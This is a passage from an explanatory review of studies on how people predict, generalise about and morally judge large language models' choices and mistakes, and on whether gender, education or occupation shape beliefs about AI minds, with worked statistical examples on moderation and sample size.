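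| Final decision | Human-like AI, with a name and a typing effect | AI described as a neutral "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

The mistake would only slightly reduce the number of right answers. The best plan would produce about 14.4 out of 20, and using the AI for everything would produce about 13.2. Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that made overuse likely, and each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages don't show how common the mistake is elsewhere.

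Their third experiment tested reactions to errors outside mathematics. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. One group saw mistakes a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable error than advice on baby food.

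Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (3.3% and 1.3%). The strange mistakes put people off even though most of Dewey's answers were useful. With some other chatbots, however, strange mistakes may be a fair warning.

### Generalising from one answer to another

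*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a wider range of subjects, with questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and literature. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's estimate for the second. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people carried conclusions over from mathematics to physics, for instance, but not from mathematics to literature.

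MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that survey participants predicted fairly well whether a person who had answered one question correctly would answer a related one correctly, but did much worse at predicting this for LLMs. They were also more likely to change their minds about an LLM after it answered wrongly than after it answered correctly.

Because of such generalisations, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. If the same user sees the second model solve advanced problems, they may trust it with basic calculus too. If they gave it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers would be wrong.

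Vafa and colleagues used their model of people's beliefs to estimate how well real LLMs would do if people chose which questions to give them. When mistakes mattered little, larger LLMs did better. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest ones, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people would be too confident in them after a short interaction. These results are simulated, because nobody in the survey chose which questions to give a model. Participants also received a flat fee, so they had less reason to answer carefully than people in experiments that paid for accuracy.

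### Expecting LLMs to be more rational than people

People seem to expect more strategic reasoning from an LLM than from a human opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 university students played the guessing game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

The best number depends on how far ahead the other players think. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67. If nobody chooses a number above 67, the target can't be more than 44, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Zero is the game's equilibrium, because if everyone chooses it, nobody can gain by changing their number. Most people stop reasoning long before that, so a player has little reason to choose zero unless the other players are likely to reason that far.

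The students chose 29 on average against humans and 23 against the LLMs. Three chose zero against humans, and 11 students did so against LLMs. When asked why, six of the 11 mentioned the LLMs' ability to reason, and another four expected the LLMs to cooperate by choosing the same number so that everyone would share the prize.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, so the students' expectation was wrong. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50.

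The students always played humans first, so practice may account for some of the difference. In the three of four sessions where they had already played other versions of the game, the average choice differed by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. In those sessions, 16.7% still chose zero against LLMs and 5.6% against humans, though this difference also narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The instructions may have contributed too, because they described the opponents as "advanced" language models.

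### Judging LLMs by a different standard

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied what people think an LLM should do, rather than what they think it will do. They ran two experiments in autumn 2025 with 2,658 participants in total. In the first, 1,153 British adults rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. One group read that a person made the decision, and the other read that a person had delegated it to an LLM. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating in their group. This method measures what people believe others approve of, which is how the researchers define a social norm.

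Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the LLM made them, including every split that gave the recipient £5 or less. The largest difference was for giving £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" inappropriate.

Participants also rated the equal split 0.20 lower when the LLM made it, so they may have disliked the delegation as well as the low offers. If disapproval of delegation fully explained the lower ratings, very generous splits should have been rated lower too, but there was no clear difference for gifts of £8 or more.

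The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The 1,505 American participants thought it was about equally appropriate to reject a low offer whether it came from a person or an LLM. But they thought it was more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from an LLM, perhaps because the LLM was giving away too much of its user's money. They had no clear objection to an LLM rejecting an offer on a person's behalf.

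People's behaviour doesn't always follow these norms. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones. Participants in that experiment played repeatedly and made real choices, while Niszczota and Antoniou asked for judgments about a single offer.

### Do the findings conflict?

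People can expect an LLM to act as humans do and still hold it to a different standard without contradicting themselves. For example, someone may expect an LLM to give a stranger 32 of 100 tokens, roughly as people do, and still think that giving so little is less acceptable from a machine than from a person.

Two of the studies used the guessing game, so their results can be compared more closely. Participants in He and colleagues' study predicted that an AI would choose 48.6, only about 2 points below the average of their own choices, while Barak and Costa-Gomes' students chose numbers 6 points lower against LLMs than against humans. Both differences are in the same direction, though the first is small enough to be due to chance. The students also came mostly from quantitative subjects, and even against humans they chose much lower numbers than He and colleagues' participants. Only people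 who understand that the equilibrium is zero have reason to expect an LLM to choose it.

The AI's role also differed. He and colleagues described a chatbot that chose for a human user, while Barak and Costa-Gomes described two chatbots as opponents. A person might expect a chatbot to imitate a user it chooses for, but to try to win as an opponent.

Most of these results fit the idea that people start from what a human would do and then adjust because the agent is a machine. Both He and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people fall back on a simple default because an LLM's behaviour is hard to predict. The adjustment was too small in most of He and colleagues' problems and went only about halfway in the mathematics experiment. Some of Barak and Costa-Gomes' students adjusted too far and expected perfect reasoning from models that chose 50. No experiment has directly tested whether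 people make predictions in these two steps.

### Which findings depend on the model

The LLMs in these experiments were old by late 2026. Most of the findings about people's mistakes depend on what those models did, but the findings about how people form their expectations do not.

| Study | Models | Depends on the model | Depends only on the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | How far predictions were from the AI's choices | Self-projection |
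| Dreyfuss and Raux | ChatGPT 3.5, Dewey | Whether relying on human difficulty or similarity misleads people | That they rely on it |
| Vafa and colleagues | Several, including GPT-4 | Larger models doing worse when mistakes are expensive | Which answers change people's expectations |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | GPT-3.5, Claude 2 | Whether it is a mistake to expect zero | Lower choices against LLMs |
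| Niszczota and Antoniou | None | Nothing | Ratings of what is appropriate |

He and colleagues compared the same predictions with three other models' choices. GPT-4o-mini gave 31.4 tokens in the first dictator game, almost exactly what participants had predicted for the AI, so the accuracy score rises from 0.20 to 0.94. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 88.9 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none, for scores of 0.07 and 0.12. Across all four models and nine problems, 31 of the 36 scores are below 0.5. Anthropomorphic projection was therefore not limited to GPT-4o, but its size varied widely. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 93% across the models, so no single prediction about "AI" could have been right for all of them.

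A newer model could make some of these expectations correct. If it failed mainly on problems that people find hard, a problem's difficulty for people would help predict whether the model could solve it. If it reasoned to zero in the guessing game, the students who expected this would be right. Dreyfuss and Raux argued in early 2025 that what is hard for people still differed from what was hard for the latest models, but only new tests can show whether this remains true.

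The findings that depend only on people can change too. Rambachan, one of the researchers behind the survey on generalisation, told MIT that people may get better at predicting LLMs as they use them more. Self-projection may also become less of a mistake as chatbots learn about their users, since a chatbot that knows someone's past choices is more likely to choose as they would. He and his colleagues still expect some excess projection, because what people want often depends on circumstances the chatbot can't observe.

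## Whether gender, education or occupation changes these beliefs

Experiments on what people expect of LLMs usually report one average for all participants, which could hide large differences between men and women or between programmers and nurses. Few researchers have checked. The one published test of whether women project their own choices onto an AI more than men do found almost no difference. There are hardly any published results on education, and the best evidence on occupation compares AI researchers with the general public, two groups that differ in much more than their jobs.

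There are far more surveys of who uses LLMs than of who believes that machines think like people. Inferring differences in belief from differences in use requires assumptions that the evidence only partly supports.

### Difference, mediation and moderation

Suppose a survey found that more women than men think chatbots have feelings. The finding alone would not show why. Women and men might use chatbots to different degrees, and use might change what people believe. Gender would then affect belief through use, which would make use a mediator. Alternatively, the same amount of use might affect women and men differently. Gender would then be a moderator, because it changes how strongly use affects belief.

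Researchers usually test for moderation with a regression that includes an interaction term, which multiplies two variables together:

belief = *a* + *b* × user + *c* × woman + *d* × user × woman

Here "user" is 1 for people who use LLMs and 0 for everyone else, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Imagine that these shares of people believe a chatbot has feelings:

| | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|
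| Men | 10% | 20% |
| Women | 20% | 36% |

The coefficients then have these values:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10% | Belief among men who don't use LLMs |
| *b* | 10 points | Difference between users and non-users among men |
| *c* | 10 points | Difference between women and men among non-users |
| *d* | 6 points | How much larger the difference between users and non-users is among women (16 points) than among men (10 points) |

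Only *d* measures moderation, and whether there is any can depend on the scale. In this example, the odds of holding the belief are 2.25 times as high for users as for non-users in both sexes, so a researcher using odds ratios would find no moderation.

When use mediates a gap in belief between two groups, the part of the gap that comes from use equals the gap in use times the effect of use on belief, provided that the effect is the same in both groups. The coefficient *b* may not measure this effect, because it is only the difference in belief between users and non-users, who may have held different beliefs before the users first tried a chatbot.

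### The argument from adoption

The argument from adoption to belief is that groups differ in how much they use LLMs, and using LLMs changes what people believe about them, so beliefs differ between the groups.

There is strong evidence that use differs by occupation and education. For gender, the evidence depends on the country and on what counts as use. These differences in use would lead to differences in belief only if the kind of use that varies between groups is also the kind that changes beliefs. If only months of intimate conversation change people's minds about a chatbot's feelings, then a gap in who has ever tried ChatGPT is irrelevant.

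Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may be false, because other factors can push beliefs the other way. AI researchers are probably an example. Computer and information research scientists are among the heaviest users of generative AI at work. If use made people see more of a mind in AI, and nothing else mattered, AI researchers should be among the strongest believers, but they are slightly more sceptical than the public about today's systems.

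Groups that use AI at similar rates can still have different attitudes towards it. American women, for example, use AI almost as much as men but are more sceptical about its impact on their lives. This is an opinion about AI's consequences rather than its mind.

### Does using an LLM change beliefs about it?

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's 2023 survey of 300 Americans is the best-known evidence that use and belief are correlated. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it as more conscious.

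The correlation could also arise because these beliefs lead people to use ChatGPT more. Someone who feels that ChatGPT understands them has a reason to keep using it, while someone who thinks of it as autocomplete may use it for a cover letter and then stop. Enthusiasm for technology could also produce both frequent use and generous ratings. This was a particular risk in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and its regular users were early adopters.

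Changes over time don't settle the question either. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were slightly lower in 2024 than in 2023, while use was spreading. But if users were 20 percentage points more likely than non-users to hold some belief, and the share of users rose by 15 points, the belief would become only 3 points more common, a change that differences between the two samples could easily hide.

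He and colleagues tested whether people who knew generative AI better were less inclined to assume that it would choose as they do. Their main analysis combined all nine problems and estimated how much more strongly experienced people's predictions followed their own choices than less experienced people's did. A negative number means that experienced people showed less self-projection. For comparison, the typical amount of self-projection was about 0.4.

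| Kind of experience | Difference in self-projection | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at least two days a week | −0.056 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Pays for a subscription | −0.001 | −0.17 to 0.17 |
| Has ever used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek | +0.082 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The ranges are wider than the usual formula would give because the standard errors rest on only nine problems. The paper marks the last result as significant at the 5% level, but it narrowly misses the stricter threshold that nine problems call for. People who had used a chatbot projected more, which goes against the idea that experience reduces projection. Judging by the standard errors, only about 30 to 40 of the 300 participants had never used a chatbot, so their answers are a weak basis for comparison.

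The results for individual problems are inconsistent. In the first bet, self-projection was 0.24 among lighter users and 0.51 among heavier ones, but in the guessing game it was 0.52 among lighter users and 0.29 among heavier ones. If people steadily learned from experience that an AI differs from them, self-projection should be lower among heavier users in both problems.

Experience didn't make predictions more accurate either. On a scale from 0 to 100, heavy users' errors in predicting GPT-4o's choices were 0.1 points smaller than those of lighter users with similar attitudes to AI, give or take about 2.6 points. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit. The result fits how most people use chatbots, because someone can ask for recipes and emails every day without ever seeing how the chatbot would divide money with a stranger.

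These results concern predictions of choices, so they do not test the link between use and beliefs about consciousness. A randomised trial could test it by offering a chatbot to some non-users and not to others, then asking both groups whether they think the chatbot is conscious. In the hospital experiment, offering a free chatbot raised use by about 17 percentage points. If use raised a belief by 20 points, an offer with that take-up would raise it by only 3.4 points on average, and a trial would need roughly 3,400 people in each group to detect the change reliably.

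### What the belief studies tested

Most of the studies recorded at least some of the three characteristics, but few published a result for them.

| Study | Gender | Education | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tested for self-projection | Not tested | Not tested |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | Not tested | Tested strategic ability instead | Not tested (all students) |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Recorded, no result | Recorded, no result | Recorded, no result |
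| Anthis and colleagues | Differences in opinion found | No result in the article | No result in the article |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Exploratory analysis only | No result in the article | AI researchers compared with the public |

Niszczota and Antoniou had the best opportunity to test whether women, graduates or people in certain jobs held an LLM to a stricter standard, because they randomly assigned people to judge either a human's decision or an LLM's. They asked about gender, education and occupation, as well as trust in LLMs and frequency of use, but their published regressions include only the amount offered, whether an LLM was involved, and the interaction between the two.

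Their data are public, so someone else could run the tests, but the results would be imprecise. Their British sample of 1,153 people was almost evenly split between men and women. On average, participants rated giving £4 out of £10 about 0.21 lower when an LLM did it. A test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gender difference of about 0.17 in that penalty (for example, 0.12 for men and 0.29 for women), but would probably miss a smaller one.

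The occupation question would be even less useful. It asked whether people worked in the private sector, worked in the public sector, were self-employed, were students or had no job. A programmer and a receptionist at the same company would give the same answer, although the programmer is far more likely to use an LLM.

### Gender

He and colleagues ran the most direct test of gender. Their regression has the same form as the one above, with a person's own choice in place of use. The interaction term measures how much more strongly women's predictions about the AI followed their own choices than men's did. The estimate was 0.005 (standard error 0.018). At face value, this means women projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as men did, give or take 0.04.

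That precision is doubtful. The researchers clustered the standard errors by problem, which allows answers to the same problem to be related but treats the nine problems as independent. Standard errors based on so few clusters tend to be too small. The problems also aren't independent, because the same 188 women and 106 men answered all nine, and a woman who expects a generous AI in one dictator game will probably expect one in the next.

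The paper gives a standard error for heavy use on each problem, which allows a rough check on the precision of the gender comparison. Combining these errors as if each person's nine answers were unrelated gives a standard error of about 0.034 for heavy use. The gender comparison should be no more precise, since the groups of men and women are less equal in size. On that basis, the gender difference could be from about −0.06 to 0.07. If self-projection were 0.40 among men, it could be between 0.34 and 0.47 among women. The experiment therefore makes a large gender difference unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

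The regression allowed women's average prediction to differ from men's in each problem, but the paper doesn't report those differences. Readers therefore can't tell whether the women expected a more generous or more cautious AI than the men did, or whose predictions were more accurate.

Anthis and colleagues report that opinions in their American surveys about AI sentience varied significantly with gender, age and how often people interacted with AI, even after they corrected for the large number of comparisons. The article gives neither the size nor the direction of these differences. The surveys also covered many subjects besides the minds of machines, such as bans on AI and rights for it, so the gender differences may not be about whether LLMs have feelings.

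Differences in chatbot use are unlikely to explain a gender gap in beliefs large enough for a survey of this size to detect. In a sample of about 1,170 people, a gap on a yes-or-no question must be at least roughly 6 percentage points to be statistically significant if about half of people say yes. In 2024, men's rate of chatbot use in the United States was about 11 points higher than women's. Even if use made people 20 points more likely to hold a belief, this difference in use would produce a belief gap of just over 2 points. The researchers' statistical models also controlled for how often people interacted with AI, so any gender difference in the results remained among people who reported similar contact with AI.

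Dreksler and colleagues examined whether gender, age, AI use, politics and religiosity predicted people's answers about subjective experience. They planned these regressions as exploratory, chose the variables later, and left the results out of the main paper's discussion. Education isn't among the predictors they list.

### Education and strategic ability

The closest thing to a test of education is a comparison by reasoning ability. Barak and Costa-Gomes examined which students expected LLMs to play the guessing game perfectly. To be classed as having high strategic ability, a student had to do three things: choose zero in at least one two-player version of the game, where zero can never do worse than any other number; find the winning number when told the opponents' choices; and make a choice that fitted the student's own predictions about other people.

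Twelve of the 72 students passed all three. The paper reports that 35.7% of high-ability students chose zero against LLMs, compared with 10% of the others. Chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The published numbers are inconsistent. The significance test compares groups of 17 and 55 students, not 12 and 60, and 35.7% can't be a share of either 12 or 17 people. One passage implies that four of the 11 students who chose zero had high ability, while another gives six or more. With so few students, moving two from one group to the other could change the conclusion.

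The comparison also doesn't fully test whether strategic ability is a moderator. It would be one if facing an LLM instead of a human changed high-ability students' choices more than it changed other students' choices. Testing this requires comparing the two changes, but the 35.7% and 10% come only from the games against LLMs. Three students chose zero against humans too, and some of them may have had high ability.

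The result is still plausible, because a student who hasn't worked out that zero is the equilibrium has no reason to expect an LLM to find it. But it provides little evidence about schooling, because all the participants were students at one university, most were undergraduates, and the researchers recruited mainly from quantitative subjects. If the ability to analyse a game matters, a mathematics graduate and a history graduate might expect different things from an LLM even though a survey would put them in the same education group. The effect of gender would be hard to test in this sample, since 54 of the 72 participants were women.

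### Occupation: AI researchers and philosophers

Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public the same questions in May 2024. The two groups' answers differed less than one might expect.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now, median | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now, average | 12% | 16% |
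| Chance that AI will never have it, median | 10% | 25% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50%, median | 2050 | 2050 |
| Tasks, out of 13, that a majority thought would require it | 0 | At least 3 |
| Importance of the AI system's own opinion on the matter (0–4) | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The researchers were a little more doubtful than the public that present systems have experiences, but more open to the possibility that some future AI will. Overall, their forecasts did not differ significantly from the public's. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't seem to make people generally sceptical.

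The public and the researchers disagreed most clearly about what an AI system's performance proves. Most of the public thought that some of the 13 tasks would require subjective experience, but there was no task that most of the researchers thought would require it. The public also gave more weight than the researchers did to what an AI system would say about having experiences. Both answers suggest that ordinary users may be more likely than specialists to infer an inner life from skilled or emotional language.

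These differences are hard to attribute to occupation. The researchers came from several countries, while the public sample was American. The researchers had published at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal, so most probably had postgraduate degrees, and men were probably overrepresented. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, which reduces the risk that only people with strong views on subjective experience replied. It would be fairer to compare the AI researchers with, say, chemists with similar qualifications from the same countries.

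Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of philosophers, whose work bears on the question. In it, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. They were more divided about future systems, with 39% favouring the view that these could be conscious and 27% opposing it. Philosophers seem much more sceptical about present systems than the American adults whom Anthis and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 42% of whom said that no existing AI was sentient. But the philosophers were surveyed before ChatGPT existed and were asked a different question.

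The views of AI researchers and philosophers don't show how occupation in general affects these beliefs, because most workers belong to neither group. There seems to be no published comparison of how nurses, accountants and programmers think about LLMs' minds or predict LLMs' choices.

### How large a difference to expect

Suppose the argument from adoption is right, and using LLMs makes people 20 percentage points more likely to hold some belief. That is a generous assumption. The video that presented LLMs as companions, which was designed to raise ratings of their mental abilities, raised the average by about 9 points when converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

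The table applies the assumption to some known gaps in use. The last column shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the resulting gap in belief at the 5% significance level, if about half of people hold the belief.

| Groups compared | Gap in use, in points | Resulting gap in belief, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men and women, any chatbot use, 2026 | 3 | 0.6 | 109,000 |
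| American men and women, daily chatbot use, 2026 | 7 | 1.4 | 20,000 |
| Danish men and women in the same occupation, ChatGPT at work, 2023–24 | 16 | 3.2 | 3,800 |
| Europeans with high and low education, any use in three months | 27 | 5.4 | 1,300 |
| American programmers and janitors, use at work | 67 | 13.4 | 220 |

The numbers in the last column come from the formula

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ *g*²

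where *g* is the gap in belief written as a fraction, such as 0.006 for 0.6 points. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of people say yes. Rarer beliefs vary less and need somewhat smaller samples. For a belief that 19% of people hold, the 109,000 falls to about 67,000.

Because the gap is squared in the sample-size formula, halving it quadruples the required sample. A survey of 300 people, split evenly into two groups, can reliably detect a gap of about 16 points, while detecting a gap of about 8 points takes 1,170 people. The difference in belief that would result from American men and women using chatbots at different rates is too small for any belief study described here to have found. The lack of a gender difference in such a study is therefore almost no evidence about whether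 use is a mediator.

Even without the 20-point assumption, a 3-point gap in use can explain at most a 3-point gap in belief, and that would require every user to hold the belief and no non-user to hold it. If a good survey found American men and women 10 points apart on whether chatbots have feelings, the difference in how many of them use chatbots could not be the main reason.

Differences in these beliefs should be much easier to detect by education or occupation than by gender. A survey of a few hundred programmers and a few hundred janitors could detect the expected difference, but it could not show that using language models caused it, because the two groups also differ in schooling, income and much else.

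Moderation is harder to detect than a simple effect. About 200 people, half of them users, would be enough to find an average difference of 20 points between users and non-users. If the difference were 25 points among women and 15 among men, detecting that contrast would take about 3,100 people, 16 times as many, even with equal numbers of male and female users and non-users.

### Why groups might still react differently

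The strongest argument for moderation is that people in different groups use LLMs for different things. Among weekly users in Enock and Margetts' British panel, women were about 8 percentage points more likely than men to use LLMs for personal and emotional support. A chatbot uses far more emotional language when consoling someone after a bereavement than when fixing a spreadsheet formula, and such language is one of the cues that make an LLM seem conscious. An hour of use might therefore change women's beliefs more than men's on average.

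In that case, purpose of use would be the moderator and gender only a proxy for it. A regression that included use but not purpose would show an interaction between use and gender, which should shrink or vanish once purpose was added. The effect on averages would also be small. If seeking emotional support made users 20 percentage points more likely to see feelings in a chatbot, the 8-point difference in that kind of use would produce a gap of 1.6 points between male and female weekly users.

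Occupation could matter more, because people in different jobs see LLMs do different things. A programmer who tests generated code finds out daily where the model fails, including on steps that a colleague would find easy. This feedback could weaken the habit of judging an LLM by what humans find hard. A manager who uses the same model to summarise reports may rarely discover its mistakes. The measures of experience used by He and colleagues (days of use, subscriptions and products tried) don't distinguish between these two people.

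Training and the way employers introduce a tool could have similar effects. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people overused an AI more often when it seemed human-like. If an employer gives its engineers a course on a model's limits and its clerks a friendly assistant with a name, the two groups may expect different things from the same software. Workers without a degree also have less access to AI training, so education could affect expectations in the same way.

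AI researchers may be reluctant to infer experience from performance because they know how LLMs work. If so, the same impressive answer should change a researcher's beliefs less than a layperson's, meaning that occupation would moderate the answer's effect. But Chen and colleagues' video explaining how these models generate text made no clear difference to the mental abilities that people attributed to LLMs. The video lasted less than five minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of research. People who were already sceptical about machine minds may also have been more likely to become AI researchers.
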